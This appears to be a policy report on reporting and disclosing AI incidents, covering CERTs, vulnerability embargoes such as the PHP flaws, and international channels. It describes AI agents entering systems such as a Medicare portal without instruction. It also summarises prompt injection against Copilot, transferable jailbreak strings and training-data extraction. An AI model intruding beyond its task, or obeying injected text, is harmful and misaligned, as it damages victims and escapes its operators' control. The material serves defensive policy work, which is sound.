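The 24-hour warning can contain very little, because it doesn't have to identify the cause. But under NIS2, the organisation that suffered the incident must send it. If an AI agent broke into a hospital in Lyon, the hospital would have 24 hours to send a warning, while the developer, which would know more, would have five days to report under the EU's Code of Practice for AI models, if the Code covers the case at all. The hospital would report to a French authority and the developer to the AI Office in Brussels, so someone would have to recognise that both reports described the same event. If the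 agent tried to get in and failed, the hospital could report the near miss voluntarily.

### A directory for governments

Some incidents need diplomats as well as technicians. An AI agent that enters a government server from American IP addresses may look like an American spying operation. If the developer has told its own government, diplomats could calm a dispute by quickly explaining that the intrusion was a laboratory accident.

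The UN has a contact directory for urgent messages of this kind. UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) traces the idea to reports by UN expert groups in 2013 and 2015. Governments agreed to create the directory in 2022, and it opened in May 2024. By then, 92 countries had named contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The number had risen to more than 120 of the UN's 193 members by October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

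Directory contacts go out of date when people change jobs, so UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, recommended regular updates. It looked at similar directories and found that a few organisations send "ping" messages to measure how long each contact takes to answer. The UN planned its first ping for 10 June 2024. An announced test is easier to pass than a real alert in the middle of the night, so surprise tests would be more informative.

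In a United Nations transcript, Vanuatu's delegate supports the directory but points out that in small countries the same few officials often have to run every contact channel. The delegate argues that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used". A separate directory for AI would give those officials another channel to monitor.

### When politics cuts the connection

In May 2019 the US government put the Chinese company Huawei on a list that restricted American business with it. FIRST, an American organisation, suspended Huawei that September on legal advice. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2019) explains that it was unclear whether information shared by members could count as a restricted technology export. FierceTelecom reported that Huawei lost access to discussions in FIRST's specialist groups and to its automated platform for sharing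 malware information. Huawei's customers in other countries could also suffer if the company learned of flaws in its equipment later than it otherwise would have.

The US government eased a similar problem for technical standards bodies in June 2020, when it let companies release certain technology to Huawei for standards work without a licence (*U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting*, 2020). A comparable exemption for incident warnings would let people send them without consulting a lawyer first.

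In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet critical of FIRST, lists the Russian central bank's response team and RU-CERT among those suspended. The security company Kaspersky objected in *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2022) that the decision undermined the trust on which the whole field depends. Droz, who sits on FIRST's board, said sanctions had forced the suspension. He compared incident responders to medical supplies, which governments usually exempt from sanctions.

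One reason for caution is that details of an unfixed flaw could end up with Russian intelligence. *When the Chips Were Down, Russian Cybersecurity Picked a Side* (Uren, 2025) discusses research showing that three Russian security firms have moved closer to the Russian state since the invasion of Ukraine. But telling a Russian hospital that someone has entered its server carries little risk, because that information is mainly useful to the hospital's own administrator. An exemption could cover warnings to victims without covering instructions for attacks.

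The UN has tried to keep CERTs out of politics. Its voluntary norms discourage governments from attacking one another's response teams, and a 2021 expert report urged governments to respect the teams' independence. According to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian association NAIIS, Russia's delegation pressed in July 2026 for legally binding agreements and a better UN contact directory. Governments can use that directory through their countries' UN membership, so an American export rule cannot easily cut off their access.

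For AI, the gap between China and the United States is the most serious, because most leading models come from those two countries. If a Chinese developer found a dangerous fault in a model that American hospitals used, or the reverse, the two sides would need a channel that trade restrictions had not closed.

### What a CERT can check

A CERT does much of its work with evidence from the victim. In both the DigiNotar and Medicare cases, defenders could act without trusting the company that knew most. The German team could examine DigiNotar's false certificate itself. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its Medicare portal within four days of reading OpenAI's email, apparently without asking OpenAI for more details.

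They would have made much less progress on questions about the model. Australia's server records could show which commands arrived and when, but not that the agent was trying to answer a question about spending on skin medicines. The model was also unreleased, so no outside team could run it to see whether it would do the same again. *You Cannot Defend What You Cannot Inspect*, a July 2026 post in FIRST's news feed, warns more generally about defending AI systems whose workings defenders cannot examine.

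| Question after a break-in | Who can usually answer it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone enter the server? | the victim, with its CERT | server records |
| What did the intruder take? | the victim in part, the developer in part | server records and the agent's transcript |
| Was it an AI agent, and whose? | often only the developer | its records of what the agent did |
| Why did the agent do it? | the developer | the task, the instructions and the model's outputs |
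| Has it entered other systems? | the developer | a search across all its records |

For an open-weight model, "the developer" in the last three rows becomes whoever was running the copy.

A CERT that receives an AI warning therefore needs someone at the developer who will answer the last three questions. Without that person, the CERT can help the hospital repair its server, but it can't warn the next hospital or say whether the agent is likely to come back. FIRST membership would give the CERT a contact at the developer, but it would not oblige the developer to search its records.

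### Harms that CERTs do not handle

CERTs deal with cyber incidents, but an AI model can do serious harm while every computer involved works as intended.

Agarwal and Nene (2025) examine this gap in India in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*. They find that the rules for India's national team, CERT-In, and the country's telecoms and data protection laws focus on cybersecurity and data breaches, and do not cover a model that treats some customers unfairly or whose performance gradually declines. In one of their examples, an AI spam filter on a phone network blocks legitimate messages. Customers could miss urgent calls even though no attack had taken place.

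Several of the earlier cases would also fall outside a CERT's usual work. Grok's sexualised images and the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police didn't involve breaking into a computer system. The twenty visa applications are a borderline case, since the agent used a public form but added unwanted records to a government system. When a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, worsens a user's psychosis or helps someone make a weapon, doctors or weapons experts need to assess the harm.

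Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation questions on ten incidents. A CERT would clearly handle two of them, the espionage with Claude Code and Moltbook's exposed database. It might also handle the articles planted to influence AI training, if it treated them as an attack on data. Most of 2026's agent break-ins, however, would be ordinary work for a CERT, at least on the victim's side.

National teams also differ in whom they serve. Dominioni and Hinkel note that some serve everyone, including the public, while others serve only part of government or industry, so a foreign developer can't assume that a national team will accept a warning about a private clinic.

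### Extending CERTs or creating AI teams

The main reason to extend CERTs to AI incidents is that they already have staff, contacts and habits that take years to build. Droz's advice to start with small cases implies that a new AI team would be unproven in its first emergency. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends building on existing incident response staff and procedures, though it leaves open where AI may need something new. FIRST has already published a policy brief on AI, and its technical meeting planned for Amsterdam in March 2027 will cover how to investigate incidents in AI systems.

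The main argument against using CERT networks is that their security staff would have to judge matters they don't understand. These staff are also busy. In June 2026, FIRST reported that the number of recorded software flaws was running 46% above its February forecast, partly because AI had made flaws easier to find. A report about a chatbot's bad medical advice could easily wait behind an urgent software repair.

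Experts on AI security have asked for dedicated systems for sharing AI incidents and threats. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what the field needed most, and these systems ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the team work for Irregular, which sells AI security services, a conflict of interest the paper discloses. The ranking supports dedicated channels but does not show that they need a new institution. It also concerns security, so it gives little guidance on cases like Grok.

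Agarwal and Nene propose that an existing government body handle AI incidents in India's telecoms sector, using a standard reporting form. India would not have to create a new office, but the body would still need people who understand AI.

The best arrangement is probably to keep the CERT as the single point of entry and put AI specialists behind it. The duty officer would acknowledge every urgent AI warning and decide who should handle it. The officer would keep break-ins within the CERT, pass questions about the model to the specialists, and send cases of bad medical advice to the health regulator. The specialists would have a named contact at each major developer. Foreign governments and developers would need only one phone number per country, and Vanuatu's officials would not have another channel to run. Countries that can't afford specialists could share a regional group, as some already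 do for cybersecurity.

The specialists' department matters. Droz criticises Britain for placing its national CERT within an intelligence service that had hacked Belgacom, a Belgian telecoms company, because foreign teams then hesitated to confide in the CERT. The NSA, an American intelligence agency, is one of three agencies behind the US practices for reporting control incidents, so a foreign government may prefer to send details of its broken systems to a civilian team.

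A separate AI team makes more sense for harms that build up slowly and involve no break-in, such as biased decisions or psychological harm. These harms rarely need a response overnight, and most of the people who can assess them don't work in computer security. The team would still need an arrangement with the CERT's duty officer, who may receive the first warning.

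## Withholding details until there is a fix

A warning has to describe a flaw in enough detail for defenders to act, but that detail may also help attackers. Security researchers handle this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they first tell whoever can fix the flaw and tell the public later.

### From private report to publication

Two international standards cover the process. ISO/IEC 29147 deals with how a vendor (the company or project that maintains a product) receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 with the investigation and repair in between. A typical case goes like this:

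1. **Report.** The finder privately tells the vendor how to reproduce the flaw. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator for help, such as CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. **Confirmation.** The vendor reproduces the flaw and works out which versions have it.
3. **Fix.** The vendor writes and tests a repair, or finds a workaround that protects users in the meantime.
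4. **Agreed date.** The vendor and the finder choose a day for publication. Anyone else who has to prepare learns of the flaw under an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy.
5. **Shared identifier.** The vendor or another authorised body reserves a number for the flaw, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same one.
6. **Publication.** The vendor releases the fix and an advisory together.

A vendor could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never agreeing to a publication date, so finders set deadlines. CERT/CC publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30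 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the fix. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

Suppose a vendor needs 60 days to write a fix. Under their policies, Google would publish the details on day 90, a month after the fix, while CERT/CC would disclose the flaw on day 45, 15 days before the fix.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published a short notice about a week after it reports a flaw to a vendor. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, so that companies that build on the product know to expect a fix. This is safe only if knowing the product's name doesn't help attackers much, which has become less certain.

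### The CVE numbering system

The shared identifier is usually a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The American nonprofit MITRE runs the catalogue with US government money, and several hundred organisations, mostly vendors, can assign numbers. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment, and some members of the CVE board announced a foundation to make the catalogue less dependent on one government.

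The catalogue outlasted that extension and was still supplying numbers in October 2026. The EU now has its own database, the EUVD, and the EU's form for reporting software flaws has a field for the number from each. The volume of reports is another strain. The security team of PHP, a programming language for websites, published 15 CVEs between July and October 2026, but also had to work through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

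CVE numbers suit flaws in products better than flaws in AI models. A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant received one in June 2025, after researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot leak a user's data. But a base model's tendency to obey hidden instructions normally gets no number. If ten products fail because they share that tendency, their flaws may get ten unrelated numbers or none.

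### Meltdown and Spectre

Embargoes get harder to manage when a flaw affects many companies. On 1 June 2017, Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM that programs could trick their processors into revealing data from protected memory. Researchers later named the flaws Meltdown and Spectre. Google's 90-day deadline would have expired on 30 August, but Google extended it because the repairs involved processors, operating systems and cloud services. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders then noticed unusual changes in the public code of the Linux operating system and worked out the reason, and the companies published on 3 January, 216 days after the first report.

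The largest cloud companies had been told of the flaws under the embargo and were already working on repairs, while many smaller ones found out when the public did. The developers of FreeBSD, another operating system, heard only in late December. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government, which learned of the flaws from the news.

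CERT/CC was outside the embargo too. It first advised the public to replace the processor, which few people could do, and soon changed this to installing updates. A national response team has to advise the public on the first day, and even a few days' notice would let it check its advice. A vendor may still see no reason to tell the team early, because it can't repair a chip.

FIRST has guidelines for flaws that affect many vendors, and ISO published a technical report on the subject in 2022. FIRST advises vendors to find out early who else is affected, bring in a coordinator if they don't know one another, and plan for a leak, which becomes more likely as the group grows. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for ten members (1 − 0.99^10) and about 63% for 100.

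### PHP, where word got out first

PHP runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them back to 2024, when a PHP developer noticed the first signs of it. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw then, and every fix risked breaking something else. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stalled for months at a time. No outsider had reported the problem, so the team had no deadline for deciding.

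On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the flaw, and Calif had a way to exploit it. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026), written by a member of that team, gives the later dates.

| Date | Event | Days since the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw | 0 |
| 27 August | PHP's team opens a private advisory | 16 |
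| 25 September | developers propose a fix | 45 |
| 18 October | they finish it, after changing 390 files | 68 |
| 20 October | word leaks | 70 |
| 21 October | PHP publishes the fix | 71 |

CERT/CC's 45-day limit would have run out on the day the developers proposed a fix, and Google's 90-day limit would have run out on 9 November.

The embargo had to include many organizations because the PHP project publishes source code, while most websites install a packaged version from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that big cloud hosts were also told early, as were firewall companies such as Cloudflare, which could block attacks on sites that had not yet updated. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz contacted some of the cloud hosts because PHP's team had no contacts there. Close to 100 vendors were involved.

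News of the flaws came out in several places on 20 October. Screenshots of an anonymous forum post spread, and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws and their CVE numbers. Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake. One forum user who helped break the news had not known of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP brought its release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

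Meanwhile, website owners acted on rumours. The most repeated advice was to switch off a setting, which helped against only one of the two flaws. Daubois found no write-up that mentioned the official first stopgap for the other flaw.

Chainguard, a software distributor inside the embargo, released fixed builds at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could compare the old and new versions to find the flaw while most users still had no update. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that other vendors had confirmed attacks and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those vendors had seen only attempts. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before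 Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October but doesn't establish whether any succeeded. Adermann has the better argument, because someone is always trying to exploit popular software. Still, an embargo agreement should state what evidence would end the embargo early and who decides.

Lorenc also says that on Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, before it had the details, Chainguard found the same flaw with its own tools and an AI model, using a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard is a specialist, and this is its own account. But if such a small hint is enough, the notices that Project Zero publishes after a week may reveal more than they did in 2025.

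*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the feared wave of attacks was largely avoided. Early help for the firewall companies probably contributed. HYVOR, a software company that uses PHP, records in its *Incident Log* (2026) that Cloudflare's protection was already in place at 03:12 on 21 October, nearly 11 hours before the fix came out. HYVOR's staff heard of the problem at 15:40, waited until 17:47 for a supplier to package the fix, and finished upgrading at 18:28.

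### Cryptographic weaknesses with no publication date

In the next case, there was no patch to wait for. On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. The three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

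On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. As protection, they recommended moving to newer "post-quantum" standards that rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish their move in the first half of 2027.

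The Record reported that the United States briefed Britain, whose cyber agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid and saw no immediate threat. The companies have not said which other governments know the details. Any government that has not been briefed must take the warning on trust or ask the United States, where the NSA, an intelligence agency, might use such a flaw itself.

Secrecy is easier to defend here than in an ordinary software case. Replacing cryptography takes years, so publishing the methods after 90 days would leave most systems exposed. The recommended step also works no matter which algorithm is weak. But a bank with thousands of systems can't tell which to replace first, and bitcoin holders can't tell whether the mathematics behind their signatures is affected. The companies haven't set a date for publishing more. They are also withholding the discovery dates, so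 outsiders can't check how promptly they told the government.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a production system, so other researchers could learn from the details at little risk.

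### Reporting to EU authorities before a fix

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires some reports before a fix exists. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software products and the remote processing they depend on. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, this duty began more than a year before the Act's technical rules for products.

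A manufacturer reports once, through a single platform, to the response team in the EU country where it has its main establishment. ENISA normally receives the report at the same time. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the national team then forwards it without delay to its counterparts in the countries where the product is available.

The report grows in stages. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* list what the manufacturer must enter about an exploited flaw:

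| Stage | Due | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | manufacturer, product, a title and, if known, the EU countries where the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | general nature of the flaw and the exploit, measures taken, measures users can take |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | full description, severity, impact, details of the update |

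The first two stages contain no instructions for an attack. A national team can also delay forwarding a report if spreading it would create a greater risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out the conditions for such a delay. In the most exceptional cases, even ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the exploit, along with notice that someone has invoked security grounds.

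This law does not clearly cover an AI agent that breaks into a system without being told to. A flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if a malicious actor has used it, and no malicious person was behind the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. If such an agent broke into a manufacturer's product, the manufacturer might still have to report a severe incident. The platform is also meant to accept voluntary reports of near misses, so a manufacturer in doubt could file one.

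### How flaws in AI models differ

Spectre is a better comparison for AI flaws than PHP. Chipmakers could make the attack harder but could not remove the weakness from processors they had already sold. Competing manufacturers' chips had the same weakness, and researchers kept finding new variants for years.

Because there is often no faulty line of code to correct, an AI developer may have to retrain the model or filter requests and answers, and another wording may get past either measure. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They warned that blocking this request would leave the memorised text in the model, where another request might still extract it.

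A flaw is also harder to confirm, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a flaw appears in 5% of attempts. A developer who tries ten times has a 0.95^10 ≈ 60% chance of seeing nothing and may reject a valid report. The developer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. By the same arithmetic, a developer checking a fix needs about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

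A flaw in one company's model can also affect its rivals' models. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found strings of text that made open-weight models answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on models the researchers could not inspect, succeeding on 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. Confirming a flaw should therefore include testing it on several companies' models, and the affected companies need to hear about it at the same time, because a developer that publishes as soon as its own filter works exposes the others.

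Downloaded copies of open-weight models, like old PHP installations, may never be fixed. Greig cites an estimate from the security company Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may not receive a patch. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and may not know who has the old one. Withholding the details gives the owners of these copies time to act only if someone tells them there is a reason to.

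Unlike with PHP, the developer of a hosted model can add a filter for all its customers within hours, without going through distributors or a circle of 100 vendors. But if the repair is silent, deployers won't know that their products were exposed, so they won't search their records for harm unless the developer tells them afterwards.

### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers often find AI flaws first, but they have had fewer protections than people who report software flaws. Some companies' terms of service forbid the tests needed to find a flaw, and researchers who run those tests risk losing their accounts or being sued. Researchers have also had to choose between telling one developer, telling several separately and posting on social media.

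In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard report form with fields for the system version, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it. They wanted developers to accept reports about any kind of flaw, including harmful or biased answers, and to promise not to punish researchers who follow published rules. They also proposed a coordination centre that would send each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw.

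Developers have adopted parts of this practice. In addition to its reporting form, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in May 2025 for jailbreaks that defeated its safeguards across many dangerous topics. Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025 but excluded jailbreaks, which it asked users to report inside the product. OpenAI's safety bug bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts cases in which an attacker's text takes over a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold keeps OpenAI from paying for flukes, but it is too high for deciding when to warn people, because an attack that works 5% of the time would succeed about 50,000 times in a million attempts.

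The EU's code of practice for advanced models comes closest to the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days unless the findings would materially increase a serious risk. These promises cover evaluators to whom the company has given access, so a member of the public who finds a flaw by chance may not be protected.

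The coordination centre has made the least progress. CERT/CC handles some reports about AI products, and several large developers share information with each other. But a researcher whose jailbreak works on six companies' models still seems to have no single place to send it.

### What an early notice can contain

An early notice should include a detail if it would change what the recipient does, and leave it out if it would mainly save an attacker work. Suppose hidden text on a web page can make an AI agent send its user's files to a stranger. The developer has filtered the text it knows about, but has no complete fix. An early notice to deployers could look like this:

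| Detail | What to write | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | all versions released from March to June, including fine-tuned copies | a deployer can check whether it runs one |
| Observed behaviour | the agent may send files to an unknown address after reading a web page | a deployer knows what to look for in its records |
| Protective step | turn off web access for agents that can open customer files | it works even if the attacker changes the hidden text |
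| Status | filter active on the hosted service; downloaded copies unprotected; next update on Friday | owners of downloaded copies know that they must act themselves |
| Contact | a phone number with someone on duty at all hours | a deployer that finds missing files can get help |

The notification leaves out the hidden text and any transcripts that contain it. This matters more for AI than for most software because an attacker could paste the text into a web page, whereas turning Chainguard's early PHP builds into an attack would have taken some analysis.

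Attackers could learn even from this notice which model to test and roughly what to look for, and they could use AI to search for the trigger. If a filter will be ready in a few hours, the developer should usually switch it on before sending the notice widely. If attackers already know the trigger, waiting mostly helps them, so the developer should send the notice immediately.

The protective step can also help attackers find the flaw. An instruction to block one unusual character would show them where to start, while an instruction to turn off web access would reveal much less. But the broader step stops deployers' agents from doing useful work, so the developer should replace it with a narrower one once the fix is ready. The developer should also test the step before sending it. Many PHP users switched off a setting during the leak and may have wrongly thought this protected them from both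 flaws.

Recipients can't easily verify a notice that leaves out the details. The developer can send the full details to a few teams able to reproduce the flaw, such as a national response team or an AI safety institute, under a Traffic Light Protocol label that limits further sharing. Those teams can then tell others that the warning is real, as Britain's cyber agency did for the cryptographic weaknesses.

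If an agent has already entered an organisation's system, the organisation needs more than an early notice. It should immediately get the times of the intrusion, the commands the agent ran and a list of what the agent took from the server. The developer can still withhold the prompt that triggered the intrusion, because the victim can secure the server without it.

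## What governments, safety institutes and companies have agreed to share

An AI safety institute that can reproduce a flaw is well placed to warn other countries, but whether it does depends mostly on goodwill. Since 2024, governments have linked their institutes in a network, the United States and China have agreed to open an incident channel, and two groups of leaders have signed declarations that mention incidents. Leading AI companies have their own sharing agreement. None of these arrangements legally obliges anyone to warn another country.

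Many governments would have little incident information to share. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The network of safety institutes

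Ten countries and the European Union agreed on the idea of a network of safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their statement of intent suggested that institutes might share information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitor harms and safety incidents where they occurred.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They adopted a mission statement with four areas of work: research, testing, common guidance and helping more countries take part. Sharing incident reports was not among them, and the statement is not a treaty, so it does not oblige members to tell each other about incidents.

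In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. The new name fairly describes the members' joint work, which is mostly working out how to test models.

Before the San Francisco meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages, and in July 2025 members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

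Agreeing in advance on how to run and score tests would help after an incident. If an agent leaked files in Japan and the institutes in Tokyo and London both tried to reproduce the leak, they could compare results without first arguing about the method. But someone at the Tokyo institute would still have to decide to contact the London one, and the network has no rule about when to do that.

Australia's experience suggests that membership in the network does not by itself bring early warnings. Australia was a founding member, but its institute seems to have learned of the Medicare intrusion from colleagues in its own government, up to nine days after OpenAI's email.

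### Agreements between pairs of institutes

Some institutes also work together in pairs. The UK and the United States signed a memorandum in April 2024 promising to develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise and exchange staff. Later that year they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The UK made similar agreements with Canada and Singapore in 2024. These memoranda are not legally binding either.

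The safety institutes needed the developers' consent to test unreleased models. The US institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to their models before and after release.

An early warning would probably pass most easily between two institutes like these, because their staff know one another and may have tested the same model. If British testers found a serious fault, they could tell the developer and probably their American colleagues within hours. Telling Kenya's government might take longer, even though Kenya helped found the network, because the testers may have promised the developer confidentiality.

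These agreements also cover testing more fully than what happens after release. If a model leaks a bank customer's file, the bank has no particular reason to tell the institute that tested the model.

### The US–China channel

China was not a founding member of the network, so it and the United States need another way to warn each other. The two governments held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the delegations as mismatched. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials.

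No official AI dialogue followed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this remarkable given the growing number of incidents. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would resume talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

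The incident channel resulted from Xi's visit to the United States on 23–25 September. In the seventh item of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used nearly the same sentence, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but wrote "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

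Neither statement is a treaty, and neither defines an incident. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a little more detail in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), where he describes a direct channel through which the two sides would alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as serious or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

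Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the same week. There, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether the incident channel has opened.

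The channel still needs clear instructions about what to send. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a Cold War precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 and which operate around the clock. The centres had such instructions. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a strategic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact, so the officer on duty doesn't have to decide whether a launch is serious.

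An AI rule could be just as concrete. For example, each government could promise to warn the other whenever a developer in its country learns that an agent has entered one of the other's government servers. That would cover accidents like the Medicare intrusion without requiring the two countries to agree on what "serious" means.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, a few days before the US–China agreement, the office of the President of Finland released *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. By 28 October, the signatories represented 22 countries and the Commission.

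The Call is a political statement with no legal force. It asks governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It does not define a serious safety incident or specify who should share reports with whom or by when.

The signatories also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". States would meet because a model had become more capable, whether or not it had harmed anyone, so an older model that failed in thirty countries at once might not trigger a meeting.

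Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the Call when his office already knew about the Medicare intrusion but had not announced it. The Call does not specify whether a government in that position should share an unverified report immediately or spend a week checking it first.

The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and South Korea did not sign in September. The American absence fits a broader policy, in which the government seems willing to exchange warnings with a rival but not to join a system that might acquire authority over American companies. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's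 *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Two days later the US government announced its incident channel with China.

### Singapore's proposed pilot

Norway and Finland held a follow-up meeting for the signatories by video on 28 October. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, used it to propose a trial of international incident reporting. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports how it would work:

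1. Interested countries and other parties agree on a common set of incident categories and on what information to share.
2. They explore how to collect and exchange that information securely.
3. They find out what works and where the practical difficulties are, then consider a wider framework.

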